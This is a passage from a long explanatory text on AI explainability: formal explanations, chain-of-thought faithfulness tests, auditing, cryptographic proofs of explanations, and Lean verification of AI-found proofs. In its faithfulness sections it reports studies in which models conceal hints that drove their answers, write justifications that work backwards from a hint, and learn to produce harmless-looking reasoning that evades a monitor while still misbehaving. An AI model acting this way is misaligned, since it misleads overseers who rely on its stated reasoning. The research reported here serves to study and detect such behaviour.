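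The critics have since softened their position. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula and instead traces the flaw to the quantity that SHAP divides among the inputs, the expected output. Its corrected scores are based on sufficiency. If a set of inputs is assigned 1 when it is sufficient and 0 otherwise, the first input in the small model scores 1 and the second scores 0. Computing these scores again requires deciding which sets are sufficient, which is hard.

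Ignatiev tested how often popular explanation tools pick out inputs that are enough to fix the output. He trained sets of decision trees on five datasets and used a solver to look for counterexamples. On lending data, the solver found counterexamples to 24 per cent of LIME's explanations, 17 per cent of SHAP's and 3 per cent of those from Anchor, a related tool that produces if-then rules. On data about reoffending, the figures were 94 per cent for LIME, 86 per cent for SHAP and 99 per cent for Anchor. In a simpler example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor explained this with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same data also has none of these, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

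The test is fairer to Anchor than to LIME and SHAP, which were never meant to find inputs that are enough to fix the output. All three are usually defended as describing the model only near the case in question. Ignatiev also reports a check of Anchor's rules in which the other inputs had to stay near the original case. Anchor estimated that its rules held about 99 per cent of the time. The check's estimate was 92 per cent for the lending dataset and about 80 per cent for two others, though the counting method could in theory be far off. If those estimates are roughly right, Anchor overestimated how often its rules held even near the original case.

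### Redundant conditions in decision trees

Rudin recommends decision trees, among other models, because people can read them. A reader can explain a prediction by listing the answers along the path that leads to it. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that these lists often contain conditions that make no difference to the prediction.

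The toy lender's rule has this problem whichever input the tree tests first. If the tree tests income first, someone with a high income and a missed payment gets the explanation "high income, record not clean", although her record alone is enough to fix the outcome. If it tests the record first, someone with a clean record, modest income and low debt gets the loan by a path that includes her modest income, which did nothing to help her. Testing debt first causes the same problem as testing income first.

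*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) discusses a published decision tree for noughts and crosses in which one path has five conditions, though two of them are enough to fix the output. The paper doubts that most people could find those two by looking at the tree. Izza and colleagues found redundant conditions in trees from textbooks and research papers, including trees that a program had optimised to be as small and accurate as possible. They also prove that for some functions, even the smallest tree must have paths with far more conditions than are needed to fix the output.

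A redundant path is still correct and faithful to the steps the tree took, but it can waste the user's effort. She might, for example, dispute the lender's figure for her income when only her record matters. A program can remove the extra conditions almost instantly. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore see a different advantage in readable models: a program can usually explain them exactly without a long search.

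### What the guarantee covers

A proof of sufficiency applies only to one model over a stated range of inputs. In the tests on digits, a free pixel could change by only 5 per cent of the brightness scale, so the network might give a different answer if a supposedly irrelevant pixel changed from black to white. But a range that allows every combination of values includes applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of repayments, and these can make an explanation longer than it needs to be. Ignatiev points out that the solver can work with a restricted range, but someone has to choose the restrictions.

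The proof also doesn't show whether the model is right. For the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, a patch of pixels containing the watermark might be a sufficient reason for the answer "horse", and the proof would then hold even if the rest of the picture showed a cat.

The toy lender's applicant can confirm that her record is enough to fix the decision by reading one line of the published rule. If the lender used a neural network, it could send her the same short sentence, but she would need the network and a solver to check it. Explanations for images may also be long. A list of 224 pixels that fixes how a digit is classified gives a precise guarantee, but hardly anyone could use it.

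In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue that pixels are the wrong level for explaining a network's answer to human users. They work with networks that classify a picture by its similarities to training pictures, like the bird classifier Rudin describes. Such a network usually explains its answer by showing the closest matches, but these may not be enough to fix the answer. In their example, a network calls a bird a royal penguin and explains this by a strong match, scored at 8, with a royal penguin's beak. Another picture could have the same beak score but also match an emperor penguin's beak and yellow neck patch closely enough for the network to answer "emperor penguin".

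Soria and colleagues instead use geometry, without a solver, to look for a set of similarities that guarantees the answer. A statement about beaks and neck patches would be far easier for a user to read than a list of pixels. But the network doesn't produce names like "royal beak", which Soria and colleagues added to make the example easy to follow. The user has to look at the matching pictures and decide what they have in common.

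## Whether the stated reason produced the output

An applicant who suspects that she was denied a loan because of her postcode needs a faithful explanation, one that names what produced the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) traces the usual definition to Jacovi and Goldberg, who in 2020 called an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Unlike a printout of the rule a computer is running, a language model's explanation may not be faithful, so someone has to test it.

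### Three parts of faithfulness

Suppose a language model reads a loan application, writes out its reasoning and then gives a decision. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat this as a question of which route information takes. If the reasoning is faithful, whatever matters in the application reaches the decision by way of the written text. If it is not, some of it takes a short cut. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they set three conditions:

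- The text determines the answer. Someone who reads only the reasoning can tell which answer will follow, so H(A | C), the uncertainty about A that remains once we know C, is low.
- The text leaves nothing important out. Once we know the reasoning, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, which in symbols is I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- The text affects the answer. If we alter C, A changes.

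Each condition can fail while others hold. A model might refuse the applicant because of her postcode and then write about her missed payments. Any reader would predict a refusal from that text, but deleting it would not change the decision. Or the model might use what it wrote about her missed payments, but only because of her postcode, while overlooking missed payments by applicants from other postcodes. The text then affects the decision but omits the role of her postcode.

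In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) would also like the reasoning to be logically correct, but they don't require it, because a model can reason badly and a faithful account would show that. They expect the text to report the factors that made a difference, not every computation.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds something irrelevant to the prompt and checks whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and contained detailed justifications for the wrong answers. In 2025 another team put a suggested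 answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. When the researchers traced its internal computation, they found that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

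Models still differ widely on this test. Jia and colleagues gave two small open models difficult science questions with hints and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of them and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3 per cent, as judged by four other language models. Jia and colleagues also tried to measure the three conditions without hints. Two kinds of measure ranked the models the same way as the hint test. A third, which compared the model's answers with and without access to its reasoning, ranked them in the opposite order. Two models are too few to validate any of these measures.

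Giving a model a hint to test whether it relies on its reasoning can also make it rely on that reasoning less. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had a small model judge who was in the wrong in 100 everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed which answer it was likely to give. With a hint, only 15 per cent did, because the hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. So a model whose reasoning doesn't affect its answer after a hint may still rely on its reasoning without one.

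### Altering a step

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Jia and Mu took questions that Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly in three or more steps. They altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined it.

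The alteration led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school word problems, 22.3 per cent on exam questions in subjects such as psychology, and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On the word problems, the model hardly ever mentioned the error and usually ignored the altered step, continuing with its original, correct reasoning.

These figures mix two things, because only the word problems had altered numbers, while the other tasks had false claims inserted in words. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations, with these rates of wrong answers:

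| Alteration | School word problems | Hard multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Across all their results, Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to task difficulty and under 1 per cent to the kind of alteration. But the table suggests that the kind of alteration can matter. On hard arithmetic, a wrong number did over three times as much damage as a false claim, presumably because the next calculation used the number.

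The reported rate for the harder reasoning tasks is probably too high. Two people rechecked a random sample and put the rate at 24 per cent, compared with 44 per cent from the automatic labels, because the scoring had marked some right answers wrong. The ranking of the three task sets did not change. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with higher rates throughout. A small DeepSeek model trained specially for reasoning followed altered steps much less often, at most 16.8 per cent of the time on any set. Nobody has run this test on models of the size that companies now sell.

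This pattern makes it harder to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. On easy tasks, a mistake in the text may not have affected the answer, and the model may have taken a shortcut that doesn't appear in otherwise flawless text. On hard tasks, the text does affect the answer, but the model tends to follow a wrong step to the end, so the supervisor has to catch it quickly. The test also can't show that text is false just because it has no influence on the answer. A model that ignores an altered sum may have done the original sum internally, as it first wrote it.

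### Finding the steps that mattered

Even when some steps matter, a reader has to work out which. Du and colleagues measured each step's importance by having the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it:

importance = share reaching the original answer after the step − share reaching it before

While solving a geometry problem, one model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, but writing this changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent, although the two sentences look equally important on the page.

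Such steps are rare. In a small model's answers to mathematics problems, only 1.8 per cent of steps produced a clear and lasting change of more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked several language models to identify these steps from the text, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training these judges on measured examples raised their scores to about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only to between 10 and 20 per cent of it when the answer was right. Obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the idea that solved the problem. All the judges were models, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do.

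Importance in this sense also differs from logical necessity. A calculation that is essential to the argument scores zero if the model was certain to write it anyway. For the same reason, Du and colleagues go too far when they conclude that extended reasoning helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". Their starting probability already includes the effect of all the reasoning still to come, so it would also be high for a model that reliably works out the answer in its written reasoning.

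### Changing the input

An explanation usually implies something about other cases. If a model cites a patient's age as its reason for diagnosing heart disease, a much younger patient with the same test results may well get a different answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test of 18 models. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly written descriptions of patients, employees or bank customers, that typically differed in one or two details. A second model predicted how the first would answer the altered case, once without seeing its explanation of the original answer and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

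gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations were informative, but most prediction errors remained.

Most of that gain doesn't depend on any special information the model has about itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The difference was smaller in the other families, though the model's own explanation always gave the larger gain.

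Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that such tests ignore randomness, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this mattered for two models. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8 per cent, while the explanations scored 35.6 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the explanations' shortfall from a perfect score.

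*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to ordinary prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. The system collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for a surprising habit. An AI investigator then edits the prompt to see what makes the habit disappear, for about $2 per case. In one conversation, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

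Another prompt asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14. The model always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show came first on the list. After the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools, which are meant to read a network's internal activity, would help predict such results. They gave a strong language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and had it estimate whether the edit would change the behaviour. The model could also consult one of three tools that turn the activity into text descriptions. None improved its predictions. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, no setting they tried on Gemma 3 changed the score by more than about 0.01.

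The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them. The same kinds of tool have helped investigators find hidden habits that researchers had trained into a model, perhaps because an implanted habit shows up as a concept with no source in the prompt. The result also covers only tools that read the network's activity, because Karvonen and colleagues barred the predictor from altering it, since that would have come close to running the experiment.

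Karvonen and colleagues also found that the explanations of two untrained Qwen models did not help predict the effect of edits, which seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues. The results probably differ because Mayne and colleagues used yes-or-no decisions about tidy records, whereas Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was surprising, and explanations are most likely to miss the cause of surprising behaviour.

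### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. One reason is that networks are built to do many things in parallel, as when Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes, and a single line of text can follow at most one of them. They also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and estimate that 21.7 per cent rest a central claim on the text being a true account of the computation. Among medical papers, the figure was 14 out of 35.

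The main reply is that the text is sometimes part of the computation. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate results, its later steps have to use what the earlier ones produced. A model planning something elaborate and harmful might then have to write out the plan, and a monitor could find it. Jia and Mu's arithmetic results fit this argument well.

But a model may need to write something without needing those particular words. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, apparently because the extra text let them do more computation. Even reasoning the model needs may omit whatever led it to consider one fact and ignore another. The reply therefore supports the claim that the text affects the answer on hard tasks much better than the claim that the text leaves nothing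 out. That is enough for a monitor looking for signs of a harmful plan, but the applicant worried about her postcode needs to know that nothing was left out.

Training can make a model's stated reasoning a better or worse guide to what produced its output. When Jia and colleagues weakened the direct route from prompt to answer during training, the model's shortcuts became more visible in its reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that when developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, some learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

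Barez and colleagues accept that a doctor may benefit from a sound textbook argument for a correct diagnosis even if the model reached it another way. But they worry that the argument could also hide a systematic error that would show up only in the model's actual computation.

### What outsiders can check

Every test so far requires rerunning the model on an altered prompt or chain of thought. The refused applicant can't do that, and the lender has a motive to supply innocent-looking explanations. But she could compare her explanation with those given to other applicants. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many applicants this check would require.

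In their model, an explanation consists of a region of cases around the applicant's own and a simple rule that is supposed to match the lender's decisions within it. For example, the lender might tell an applicant that it refuses nearly everyone whose income and debts are close to hers. The explanation is bad if the rule disagrees with the lender's decisions for more than a chosen share of the people in the region. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate what proportion of all explanations are bad.

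To test one explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region. Let λ be the share of all applicants in the smallest region that any explanation uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that any auditing method fails at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations, unless the sample is roughly as large as 1/λ. They also describe a method that succeeds with a sample of about that order, so whether an audit is feasible depends mainly on the size of the regions.

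If every region covers a tenth of all applicants, the task is manageable. But regions can shrink very fast as the number of inputs, d, grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the lender refuses only those on the middle one. Suppose the explanation for a case on the outer sphere must use a ball-shaped region and a straight boundary. Then either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. With 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion. The lender could invent an explanation for every decision, and applicants would almost never find two that could contradict each other.

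Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's theorem is narrower than the conclusion they draw from it, that groups of users can never audit explanations for typical modern models. The theorem concerns the worst case, and they accept that some explanations of data in tables with few columns can be audited. It doesn't cover SHAP, which specifies no region. It also assumes that the auditor can't choose the applicants, whereas an auditor who could submit invented applications could fill a region deliberately. But a lender has little reason to answer thousands of invented applications, which is why Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend an official auditor with access to the model.

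### Proving that an explanation came from the model

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two cryptographic tools to let a lender prove how it produced an explanation while keeping its model secret.

The first is a commitment, a short string that the lender computes from its network's weights and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't later produce different weights that match it. This stops the lender from using one model for decisions and another that looks more acceptable for explanations.

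The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In a traditional illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. His friend then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. He becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is red. Similarly, an honest lender can always convince the applicant, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so. The lender's proof is a small file, so they don't need a long exchange.

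ExpProof applies these tools to LIME, the method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on variations of a case:

1. The lender commits to its weights and to a secret random number.
2. The applicant sends her file, along with a random number of her own.
3. The two numbers together generate 300 variations of her file, so neither side can choose convenient ones.
4. The lender runs the network on the variations and fits LIME's straight-line model. It sends her the decision, the five inputs with the largest weights in that model, and a proof that it did all of this correctly with the committed network.
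5. Her computer checks the proof against the published string.

Checking takes much less computation than repeating the work. For instance, to show that it fitted the line properly, the lender supplies extra numbers that limit how much better any other line could be. The applicant's computer only has to confirm that limit, without searching for the best line itself.

In the tests, producing a proof took up to about a minute and a half on a large server. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. LIME is uninformative when every variation gets the same decision, so Yadav and colleagues built a second version that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision. Its proof took nearly five minutes to produce and 0.3 seconds to check. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units each and fewer than a thousand weights. Converting the weights to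 a form the proof system could handle reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent.

The proof establishes that the lender ran LIME correctly on one fixed network, but not that LIME describes that network well, which Ignatiev's counterexamples give reason to doubt. The explanation also leaves out an input that ranks sixth. Yadav and colleagues warn that a lender could train its network to make biased decisions and still yield explanations that look innocent, then commit to that network and prove everything honestly. Ruling this out would require a further proof about how the lender trained the network.

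A simpler proof might be more useful for the applicant's question. Cryptographers already use zero-knowledge proofs to verify single outputs of secret models, so the lender could prove what its committed network decides when only her postcode changes. One comparison might not be enough, because her missed payments alone could be sufficient for a refusal. She would also have to ask what the network decides for someone with a clean record in her postcode and in another.

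## Answers that come with a proof

ExpProof let an applicant confirm what a secret network had computed. Many problems allow a simpler method, in which the program that finds an answer also produces a certificate. This is extra output that lets someone confirm the answer without trusting whoever produced it. A second program, the checker, reads both the answer and the certificate, then accepts or rejects the answer. The checker can be short enough for a person to read even if the answer came from a network with billions of weights.

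Suppose a university must fit six exams, A to F, into three time slots. Two exams clash if some student is taking both. Exam A clashes with all the others, and B clashes with C, C with D, D with E, and E with F, which makes nine clashing pairs. Mathematicians call this a graph-colouring problem. The exams are points, each clash is an edge joining two points, and the slots are three colours. The two ends of every edge must have different colours.

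There are 3⁶ = 729 ways to assign the slots, and only six of them avoid every clash. Here is one:

| Exam | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

To check this timetable, we confirm once for each of the nine pairs that its two exams are in different slots. The check is the same whether the timetable came from an experienced administrator, a neural network or a lucky guess. With 100 exams there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible assignments, but at most 4,950 pairs to check. Nobody knows a method that finds a colouring quickly for every large graph.

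A checker is complete if it accepts every correct answer that comes with a good certificate. It is sound if it rejects every incorrect answer, whatever certificate comes with it. Accepting everything would make a checker complete but not sound, and rejecting everything would do the reverse. A checker that looks at every pair is both complete and sound. Soundness protects the user, because a careless or dishonest producer may fail to convince her of a true answer but can't convince her of a false one.

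### When the answer is no

Now suppose a student signs up for both B and F. The timetable above no longer works, and neither does any other. Proving this means ruling out all 729 assignments, which a short argument can do here. Whatever slot A takes, the other five exams must share the remaining two. If B takes one of them, C must take the other, D must take the same slot as B, E the same as C, and F the same as B, so B and F clash.

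We were lucky that this graph has such a regular shape. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) explain in *iSMC* that, unless NP = coNP, any system of written certificates that a logical formula has no solution will sometimes need certificates too long to read in a reasonable time. NP = coNP would mean that every problem with short, easily checked certificates for "yes" also has them for "no", which most computer scientists doubt. The same difficulty applies to colouring. Czerner and colleagues built a program that avoids long certificates by letting the checker question the producer over several rounds.

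Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek came across an extreme case in 2016. They asked whether we can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. We can do this for the numbers up to 7,824, and the certificate is a list of their colours, which takes up less than a kilobyte. Adding 7,825 makes it impossible, and their proof of that filled almost 200 terabytes. *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (2016) called it the new longest computer proof.

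### Programs that show their work

A certifying algorithm outputs a certificate with every answer. *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* compares the certificate to an American tax return. A taxpayer looking for the best return might explore much of the tax code, but the return relies on only a few rules, so it is fairly easy to audit. The alternative is to prove in advance that the program gives a correct answer to every input. That can be much harder, and the methods for understanding a neural network well enough to attempt it are still immature.

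Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" true. If it finds such values, they are the certificate. If there are none, the solver can write a log of the facts it derived on the way to a contradiction. For example, it may derive A from "A or B" and "A or not B", and a checker can confirm that step without any information about why the solver took it. According to *Verified Substitution Redundancy Checking* (2024), modern SAT solvers emit such a proof whenever they report that a problem has no solutions, and people then check it with software that has itself been proved correct.

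If a certificate fails its check, the user avoids a wrong answer but has no answer to use. She can run the program again, but it may fail again, and some decisions can't wait. *Designing Decision-Making Systems* gives the example of an aircraft in difficult weather, whose control software has to keep choosing actions and may have no safe default.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most mathematics is awkward to express as a SAT formula, so mathematicians use proof assistants instead. The AI systems of 2026 mostly use one called Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013. People and AI systems can find a proof by any method, but it must then pass a check by a small program called the kernel, which applies only the fixed rules of Lean's logic.

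Lean's website gives a short example of a definition:

n is prime if 1 < n and no k with 1 < k < n divides n

It then proves that every number above 1 has a prime factor. The kernel can confirm that the proof follows from the definition, but somebody has to read the definition to check that it matches what people mean by "prime".

That is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still accept it as a statement, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof of it. For example, if someone had restricted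 n to multiples of 4, Lean would have accepted an argument that Fermat himself knew.

The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, but for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything.

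Some theorem statements are too long to check casually. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is decent evidence, since a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a hasty effort to put the whole subject into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

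Users also have to check the proof for added assumptions. The public project *p-neq-np-lean* advertises a "machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP", which would settle the most famous open problem in computer science. Its description also mentions two axioms, which its author says are classical results with published proofs. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so at most it has confirmed that P ≠ NP holds if both are true and correctly stated.

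### Who checks the checker?

Everything in Lean depends on the kernel, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in it. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. He has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

Lean's developers had long advised users to run a proof through several independent checkers, in the hope that they wouldn't share a bug. Breitner went further and supervised Anthropic's Claude while it wrote a checker called con-leche, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts a false theorem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator writes that users still have to trust that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions, which the proof assumes, and that the software used to turn con-leche into a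 running program has no bugs. Because of the possible bugs, Breitner had AI translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method.

This is somewhat circular because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But for a false theorem to be accepted, a bug in the official kernel would have to have affected that particular proof, and the theorem would also have to pass checkers that other people wrote in other languages.

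Needing a lot of computing power can also make a check less independent. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He finished the job on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A sceptic would rather not run the check on a computer that belongs to the proof's producer.

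### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule about its zeros, the inputs at which it equals 0. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the rule gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. It fits on one line:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

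On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper explaining the argument. The next day, the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct.

Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), gives these grounds: dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. People had written the Mathlib version earlier, for a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and experts had vetted it. So neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted that version to suit the proof.

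An outsider can repeat much of this. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the whole proof as a single 61.6-gigabyte file. Con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large server. The check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most laptops have, but a university department could easily manage it.

### Understanding the Riemann hypothesis

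From all this, mathematicians learned that the hypothesis was true but almost nothing about why. Alpöge had said that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000. Alpöge added that most of the material was probably unnecessary.

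Others began to analyze the proof at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages. The first, by far the hardest, shows that certain sums over primes stay below a limit. The second shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would push those sums over the limit, so there can't be one. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros on the left.

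Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. According to his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the guide derives the hypothesis from the limit on the sums but does not prove the limit, which it reduces to thirteen unproved hypotheses. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. A week later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a much shorter derivation that, like Rubinstein's guide, leaves out the central arithmetic estimate.

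Within two weeks, mathematicians had readable accounts of why the limit implies the Riemann hypothesis, but these accounts still relied on the Lean code for the limit itself. Mathematicians clearly wanted to know more than whether the hypothesis was true. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge for a talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

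Human understanding need not lag so far behind a proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof of a weaker result that human experts had already worked through. For an earlier result about the zeta function, Anthropic had Alpöge and another mathematician determine what Claude had done and how it related to previous research, while a colleague and Claude produced the Lean version.

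### The refuted hypothesis about hard problems

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition is an "or" of three yes-or-no variables or their opposites. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it separately, with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm, and this refutation also has a Lean version. The website that hosts it labels human understanding of the text as "some parts".

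A machine can check a proof, but a person has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider confirms that OpenAI's Lean statement does so, but with a weaker speed bound than the paper gives. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but the machine check does not cover the paper's stronger one.

He also used the paper's own settings to work out how large an input must be before the new algorithm does more than try every possibility. The faster of its two versions does only that on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could hold an input that large. A company that schedules aircraft with a SAT solver therefore gains nothing from this algorithm, and it could not have learned that from being told that the Lean proof is valid.

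### Reasons to believe and reasons why

A successful check is an excellent normative reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is also rationally verifiable for anyone who can run the checkers, because neither the checkers nor the definition of the hypothesis depends on Alpöge's word or Claude's. But someone who runs them may still have no idea why the hypothesis is true.

Philosophers of mathematics have long distinguished proofs that explain a result from proofs that merely establish it. Consider the formula for adding the first n whole numbers:

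1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

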